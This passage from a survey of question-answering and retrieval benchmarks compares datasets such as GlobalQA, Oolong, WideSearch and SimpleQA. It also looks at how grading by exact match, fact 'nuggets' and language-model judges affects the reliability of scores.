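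Models can get about half of the available score from memory, so MoNaCo scores also need a closed-book run for comparison. Wolfson and colleagues did not test agents that search repeatedly, the systems best suited to such questions. They labeled 16.1% of the answers as changing every year and another 34.1% as changing every few years, so many stored answers will go out of date, though the dataset records the date of each one.

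### Counting and ranking

Luo and colleagues built GlobalQA, a set of more than 13,000 questions, from more than 2,000 résumés. To answer a question, a system must count the people who meet some condition, find the highest or lowest value, sort entities, or name the top few. About 43% of the questions require more than 20 documents, and none requires more than 50.

Nobody could check so many documents by hand for every question, so Luo and colleagues worked backwards from search steps to questions. A program chose two to five search steps at random, ran them, and combined the results. A language model from DeepSeek then went through the whole collection to add documents that the search had missed. The program calculated the answer, and templates turned the steps into a question. The arithmetic is reliable, but the stored answer can be wrong if the model misjudged which résumés belong.

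The benchmark scores the final answer by token F1 and the retrieved documents by document F1, which uses the set formula. A system that retrieves 20 documents for a question that needs 50 can score at most 0.57 on document F1, even if all 20 are among those 50.

None of the four existing RAG methods tested averaged more than 1.6 out of 100 on token F1 with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, whereas the same methods scored between 16.6 and 41.1 on HotpotQA with the 7-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues' own system keeps résumés whole, filters them with a language model and uses code to count and sort. It scored 6.6 with the largest model.

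Scores this low are hard to interpret. On the counting questions, a method called FLARE had a document F1 of 0.00, so it found essentially none of the needed résumés. It still scored 2.33 with all three model sizes, and with two of them this was the highest counting score of any method, including the researchers' own. Repeating a common small number would produce that pattern. The sorting questions are scored with token F1, which ignores word order, so a list of the right entities in the wrong order can get full marks. There was no run with all the needed résumés supplied, which would help to separate hard questions from faulty stored answers, and no test with stronger models.

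*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests only aggregation, giving the model the whole text so that it doesn't have to search. In the synthetic half, the text consists of hundreds or thousands of short items, such as text messages that may be spam, and the model must say how many belong to each class or how the proportions changed after a certain date. The other half uses transcripts of "Critical Role", a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans had already recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and these records supplied the answers.

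A count gets partial credit, calculated as

score = 0.75^|stored number − model's number|

A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. Bertsch and colleagues varied the proportions of the classes at random, so that a model can't rely on typical proportions. They also calculated what random answers would score. A model that misses three spells and counts three others twice still gets full marks, though a list would show both errors.

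The researchers asked models 100 transcript questions without the transcripts to see whether they had memorised the fans' statistics. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got about three right on average, some by naming a type of roll common in any game. The table gives scores on the benchmark itself, by length of text in tokens.

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
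|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Classifying each item is easy. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct class beside each item, four models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the errors came from selecting and adding up the items. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 largely because it often answered that the task was impossible. With 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5.

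Retrieval didn't help here either. GPT-5 with BM25 search, a code execution tool and up to five steps scored 16 points lower on single transcripts than GPT-5 reading the whole text. That agent is very simple, and a better one could do more. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the synthetic half by having a model classify each item separately and adding up the results.

### Complete lists from the web

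In *WideSearch*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask agents to fill in tables. One task is to list every concert that Taylor Swift gave from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue, for a total of 533 rows. The 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, are based on real user queries. In a sample of 100, people needed an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages per task. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer completely from memory, but this filter is weak for large tables, because it keeps a question even if a model knows nine tenths of the cells.

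They score cells and rows by F1 and also report the share of tables that are entirely correct.

| System | Tables entirely correct (%) | Row F1 | Cell F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of agents, o3 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Team of agents, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

The human figures come from only 20 tasks, so 20% means four tables. The strict score mostly reflects the size of the tables. An English table has 939 cells on average, and a system that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole table right only 39% of the time. When the model Kimi K2 tried each task 128 times, its best attempts had a cell F1 of nearly 80, but it got fewer than a fifth of the tables completely right even once. Agents left out more than they got wrong. Wong and colleagues found that they often failed to break the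 request into enough searches, or gave up after one failed search.

DeepSearchQA has 900 handwritten questions, some with one answer and some with a list. One asks for all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Naming the source and year keeps the stored list from going out of date. Three reviewers also researched each answer independently. These were the results in January 2026, in percent:

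| System | Fully correct | All items plus extras | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 76.9 |

GPT-5 is ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on fully correct answers but behind it on F1. The gap in fully correct answers is within the margin of error, which is about three points on each figure. In a comparison of search tools by OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many companies' models, the best result by August 2026 was 77.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of search. OpenRouter calls this figure accuracy, which may not match the measure in either column.

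DeepSearchQA checks only the final list. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, this can't distinguish an agent that reasoned correctly from one that guessed well, although guessing a complete list is much harder than guessing one name.

### Many look-ups or a chain of them

Wong and colleagues describe the work that WideSearch tests as "more repetitive than cognitively complex". Finding one row of the concert table doesn't help to find another, so a person could give each year to a different assistant and combine the results at the end. A figure of 2,665 cells therefore measures how much a system can collect without losing track, but it is little evidence of whether the system can use one fact to find the next, as a MuSiQue chain requires.

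Wolfson and colleagues compared benchmarks on both dimensions, using GPT-4o to split 200 questions from each of the others into steps:

| Benchmark | Pages per question | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| MuSiQue | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| QAMPARI | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| MoNaCo | 43.3 | 5.0 |

QAMPARI needs more than six times as many pages as HotpotQA but fewer steps. MoNaCo needs more of both, though its steps include operations such as counting and sorting, so a five-step question may not need five linked look-ups. Its questions typically need a large number of short chains of look-ups. In the question about party leaders, the list of parties leads to hundreds of separate searches, and a party missing from that list will be missing from every later step.

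The page counts can also be higher than the number of pages a system needs. MoNaCo's question about the youngest NBA team in 2021 needs 550 Wikipedia pages if the system works out every player's age, but a single web page ranking the teams by average age would answer it.

*DeepWideSearch* (2025) tries to test both abilities at once by requiring an agent to reason its way to the right entities and fill in a large table about them. Agents completed 2.39% of its tables on average. This rate doesn't separate failures of reasoning from failures of collecting, since agents also complete few of WideSearch's tables, which don't require the extra reasoning. According to *A-MapReduce* (2026), which describes a system tested on the benchmark, *DeepWideSearch* also scores whether the agent found the right entities. This score comes closer to measuring the chained part, but 135 of the 220 questions were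 built with a method that the benchmark's makers say produces significantly easier questions than the other method.

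## Can longer answers be graded reliably enough to replace short ones?

A grader can treat a list or a table as a set of short answers and compare each entry with a stored value. An explanation or a summary has no single correct value, and two good ones may share few words, so someone has to decide which points matter and how much to penalize errors. The main argument for short answers is that they avoid most of these decisions.

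### One answer that nobody can dispute

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) designed OpenAI's SimpleQA around this argument in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Its 4,326 questions test what a model has memorized, without retrieval. Each question must have a single answer, so a writer has to ask which city or which company Barack and Michelle Obama met in, rather than where they met. The answer must not change over time, and a web page must support it. A second person answered every question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

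A language model then marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers read 300 marked replies and disagreed with the model on two. A third person also answered 1,000 of the questions, and the model marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of the 56 were right, 13 were the person's mistakes, and 28 resulted from faulty questions, such as one that asked for a distance without specifying driving or flying. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

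Whether models that give accurate short answers also write accurate long ones "remains an open research question".

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more faults when they cut the set down to 1,000 questions, such as 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. At one stage they removed 145 of 1,218 questions because the wording was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is 12%, four times the earlier estimate. Part of the difference is probably because they preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and a faulty stored answer makes every model look wrong.

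They also replaced many numerical answers with ranges. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader now accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, so grading even numerical answers involves some judgment. The grading prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) goes further and lets the judge overrule the stored answer using general knowledge, under strict conditions.

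Models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so its questions are too easy to compare retrieval systems. Its method of writing and checking questions still applies to retrieval benchmarks.

### Right answers that string matching rejects

Most retrieval benchmarks still use exact match, which makes more mistakes than SimpleQA's grader. *What's in a Name?* (2021) gives the example of a model that named Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive and got no credit because the stored answer was "Timothy Donald Cook". Also accepting the aliases listed in Wikipedia or the database Freebase raised exact-match scores by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on SQuAD. The researchers checked 150 of the newly accepted answers by hand, and 145 were correct.

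Such errors matter more because they don't affect every system equally, as Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) showed in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They ran 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions and judged all 1,490 distinct answers themselves, using a search engine where necessary. They also had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, compare each answer with the stored one. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method accepted for five of the systems.

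| System | Exact match | InstructGPT as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no retrieval or examples | 12.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, no retrieval, 64 examples | 33.9 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT given examples ranked eleventh of 12 systems by exact match but first by human judgment. Without examples, InstructGPT tended to write long statements, which rarely match a stored string. Across all 12 systems, the exact-match ranking had a Kendall's τ of only 0.23 with the human ranking, and token F1 did little better, at 0.37. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

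The InstructGPT judge did much better, at 0.75, but it accepted too many long answers that people had rejected. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT wrote without examples, and 47 of these contained unsupported claims. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, perhaps partly because it was grading its own output. GPT-4 accepted only nine. Human grading was also inconsistent, as the two annotators disagreed on 13.6% of the answers and a third had to settle them.

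*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found a similar problem on one of two benchmarks. On Natural Questions, string matching put all five systems in different positions than people did, but on TriviaQA the two rankings were identical. Short-answer benchmarks are therefore easy to grade only if systems give short answers. Most current systems write sentences unless their prompt prevents it, so these benchmarks often need a language-model judge as well.

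### Counting the facts in a long answer

Word overlap is also a poor measure for long answers, as the scores on HolisQA showed. A more careful method is to split the ideal answer into separate facts and count how many the reply contains. Assessors at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs, introduced this method in 2003 and called the facts "nuggets". *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated version for TREC's 2024 RAG track, where systems had up to 400 words to answer each of 301 Bing queries that called for more than a name or date.

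GPT-4o reads the passages relevant to a query and lists up to 20 facts. It labels a fact "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if the fact is useful but not essential. It then decides whether the reply supports each fact fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

vital score = vital facts fully supported / all vital facts

A second score applies the same rule to all the facts. One query asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. A reply written by GPT-4o explains that they captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to European traders, and that their role was crucial to the trade. These are five of the facts on the automatic list:

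| Fact about African rulers | Label | Does the reply support it? |
|---|---|---|
| They captured and sold slaves to Europeans | Vital | Yes |
| They waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Their involvement was crucial to the trade's scale | Vital | Yes |
| Their trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly |

Two of the four vital facts have full support, so the vital score for this sample is 2/4 = 0.5. The score over all five facts is 2/5 = 0.4.

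A NIST assessor edited another automatically generated list of facts for the same query and marked the same reply by hand. In a sample of five facts from that list, the only vital one was the sale of slaves to European traders, which the reply supported. The reply left out the other four, which were labeled "okay", such as the sale of debtors and criminals. On this sample, it scores 1/1 = 1.0 for vital facts and 1/5 = 0.2 for all facts. A complete list has 14 to 19 facts on average, so one label usually matters less than it does here. But the score still depends on someone's judgment of which facts are essential, which isn't needed when a short answer is checked against a stored name.

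Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human scores for 45 sets of submitted answers. For 36 queries, assessors edited the draft lists and marked the answers themselves. The automatic and human rankings of the submissions had a τ of 0.887, meaning they agreed on the order of roughly 94% of pairs. On single queries, the average τ was only 0.49, or agreement on about 75% of pairs. This average rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o marked the answers against the assessors' edited lists.

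For a further 20 queries, assessors wrote the lists from scratch, and agreement on the whole ranking fell to 0.73. Pradeep and colleagues point out that the smaller number of queries may explain part of the drop. They did not measure how often two assessors would agree, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between people.

Fact counting is therefore reliable enough to compare systems over dozens of queries, but much less reliable for judging a single answer. This limits its use for the document-level scores discussed earlier, since one misgraded answer can make a system lose credit for a whole document. It also takes more work. An assessor needed about two and a half hours per query to write a list of facts, or about one hour to edit a draft, although the same list can then be used for any number of systems.

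### Penalising errors and padding

The TREC score measures only recall. A reply that contains every fact and adds a false one gets full marks, and apart from the word limit, nothing discourages padding. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, deal with false statements by adding a separate test of correctness. One language-model judge decides whether the reply conflicts with the stored answer, and another checks each fact. For each question,

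score = share of facts covered if the reply is correct, and 0 if it is not

A reply with six of eight facts and no errors scores 0.75, while one with all eight facts and a wrong quantity scores 0. This rule is sensible for someone who will act on the answer, but it makes the score depend heavily on one yes-or-no verdict. A wrong verdict from the first judge therefore changes the score much more than a wrong judgment about one fact.

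The benchmark has 500 questions about an invented technology company, along with roughly 500,000 synthetic emails, chat messages, tickets and other documents. Sun and colleagues work at Onyx, which makes AI software for this kind of search. They compared three systems, all using GPT-5.4 to write the answers. One was an agent that explored the files with command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question.

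| System | Correct answers (%) | Facts covered (%) | Needed documents found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 68.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| Neural search | 51.4 | 42.9 | 46.0 |
| Command-line agent | 60.6 | 61.1 | 55.8 |

BM25 gave more correct answers, while the agent covered more of the facts. The averages aren't enough to determine which has the higher combined score, because that depends on whether the complete answers are also the correct ones. The benchmark is also closer to a look-up test than its long answers suggest, because the researchers wrote 360 of the 500 questions from a single document each, and only ten require synthesis across the whole collection.

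*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models understand research papers, also considers conciseness. It has language models rate each answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, completeness and conciseness. It combines the first two ratings into a harmonic mean, as in F1, and then adjusts the result for conciseness. GPT-5 scored 68.2 before the adjustment and 37.5 after it.

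Most of GPT-5's drop from 68.2 to 37.5 comes from the arithmetic. The published figures match the first score multiplied by conciseness, which was 54.9% for GPT-5. The formula can also change the ranking. Claude 4 was 1.6 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 before conciseness was counted and almost eight points behind afterward, because its answers were longer. Neither order is wrong, since some readers want a full explanation and others want a quick one. Benchmark makers have to choose between them, but they can largely avoid the choice by accepting only a name as the answer.

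### Asking a judge which answer is better

For a question about a whole collection, such as its main themes, it may be impossible to write a complete list of facts. The Microsoft team that introduced GraphRAG instead had a language model compare two systems' answers. According to *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, the model picks the better answer on four criteria: comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment (how well the answer helps a reader form a judgement) and directness. A system's win rate is the share of questions on which its answer wins.

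*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers and whichever answer comes first. In one test, 23 answers were padded with repetitive lists. Two of the three judges each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

The 2025 retest of GraphRAG measured these effects by comparing LightRAG with itself. Two runs of the same system should win equally often, but changing the order of the answers changed the win rates by more than 30 points. In a separate test that averaged both orders, a 25-token difference between answers of about 200 tokens gave the longer ones a lead of more than 50 points. When one run's answers were both first and longer, it won 90% to 10%, and four other judge models made the same mistake.

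Repeating a comparison can also change the result. The researchers compared plain RAG with another graph-based system, FastGraphRAG, five times on the same questions, after correcting for order and length. Each system won twice, and they tied once. A single run could therefore have shown a win for either system or a tie.

To correct for this, the researchers showed the judge both orders, repeated the whole evaluation 25 times, allowed ties and had the system with the shorter answer write a longer one. LightRAG had led plain RAG by 72% to 28% under the original procedure, but fell slightly behind after the corrections. On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers had reported a win rate of 66.7% against plain RAG, but in the retest it was 39.1%. FastGraphRAG came first overall, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, plain RAG and LightRAG. The graph-based systems' advantage generally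 grew with the size of the collection.

The length correction changes the briefer system's answers, and a reader might have preferred the originals. The researchers also discarded the 15% of answer pairs whose lengths they couldn't match.

They also criticized the questions. Microsoft and LightRAG's developers had a language model write questions from the opening and closing parts of documents, which can produce very vague ones. For a Harry Potter novel, this method produced a question about which quantitative methods can predict box-office success. Forty readers rated how well the novel could answer a sample of such questions, giving them an average of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for questions based on specific entities and passages. When the documents can't answer a question, a judge comparing two answers to it is mostly comparing style.

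Han and colleagues found order effects with the newer GPT-5.4 as the judge as well as with GPT-4o, although the main trends stayed the same after they averaged the two orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a system wins only if the judge picks it both times; otherwise the pair is a tie. The study also has a model from a different company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check 50 of the questions. These measures remove most of the advantage of coming first but do nothing about the preference for longer answers.

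### Better evidence that never reaches the answer

Even a perfectly reliable grader would measure the whole system, including the model that writes the answer. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) tested how much retrieval affects that final score. For each of 54 queries from the TREC track, they chose ten documents from the same 100 search results. The same 7-billion-parameter model then wrote answers of about 12 sentences.

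They chose documents in three ways. The first picked those that seemed most relevant. The second, their own method, split the query into sub-questions, estimated which documents answered each, and picked documents that complemented one another. The third, called an oracle, used the benchmark's record of which documents contain which facts. No real system has that record, so the oracle shows roughly how good the selection could be.

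| How the documents were chosen | Facts in the documents | Facts in the answer | Sentences that their citations support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.791 | 0.239 | 0.715 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 0.799 | 0.266 | 0.711 |
| Oracle | 0.888 | 0.247 | 0.642 |

The oracle's documents contained nine percentage points more of the facts than those chosen by Tu and colleagues' method, but the answers based on them contained slightly fewer facts, a difference well within chance. In every case, the answers included less than a third of the available facts. Tu and colleagues suggest that a short answer has no room for many unrelated points, but they did not test this explanation.

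They then kept the ten documents chosen by their own method and changed only how the model used them. The model criticised its answer, named the documents it had neglected and wrote a new version. After two rounds, the vital score had risen from 0.338 to 0.424. Asking for a longer answer at the start had made no difference to the score, and improving retrieval by nine points hadn't raised it either.

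Judging retrievers by the final answer can therefore be misleading. A better retriever may not score higher, and a better writing prompt can be mistaken for better retrieval, as the earlier comparisons of graph-based systems suggested. Testers can reduce the problem by using the same writing model and prompt with every retriever and by reporting how many of the needed facts each one found.

The experiment used a small writing model from 2024, and a stronger one might use more of the evidence. The oracle's lead may also be smaller than it looks. A language model linked facts to the documents that contain them, and when human assessors checked these links, only about 69% were right. The oracle's choice of documents and the coverage score both relied on the links, so the oracle was probably credited with some facts that its documents didn't contain.

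*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports the opposite result with stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 50 multi-hop questions, models were more accurate when given a long input that always contained the evidence than when they had to search, even if the search returned 100 passages. Searches that returned 200 passages included every needed fact for 90% of the questions. At that size, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was equally accurate with search and with the long input, at 68%, while GPT-5 was four points less accurate with search.

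The two studies differ in their models, questions and samples, so neither refutes the other. The form of the answer may also explain part of the difference in their results. In a multi-hop question with one short answer, a missing fact can make the whole answer wrong, so better retrieval directly affects the score. In a summary of fixed length, the model can replace a missing fact with another and lose little of its score. If this explanation is right, short answers are the more sensitive test of a retriever, provided the question can't be answered without the missing fact.
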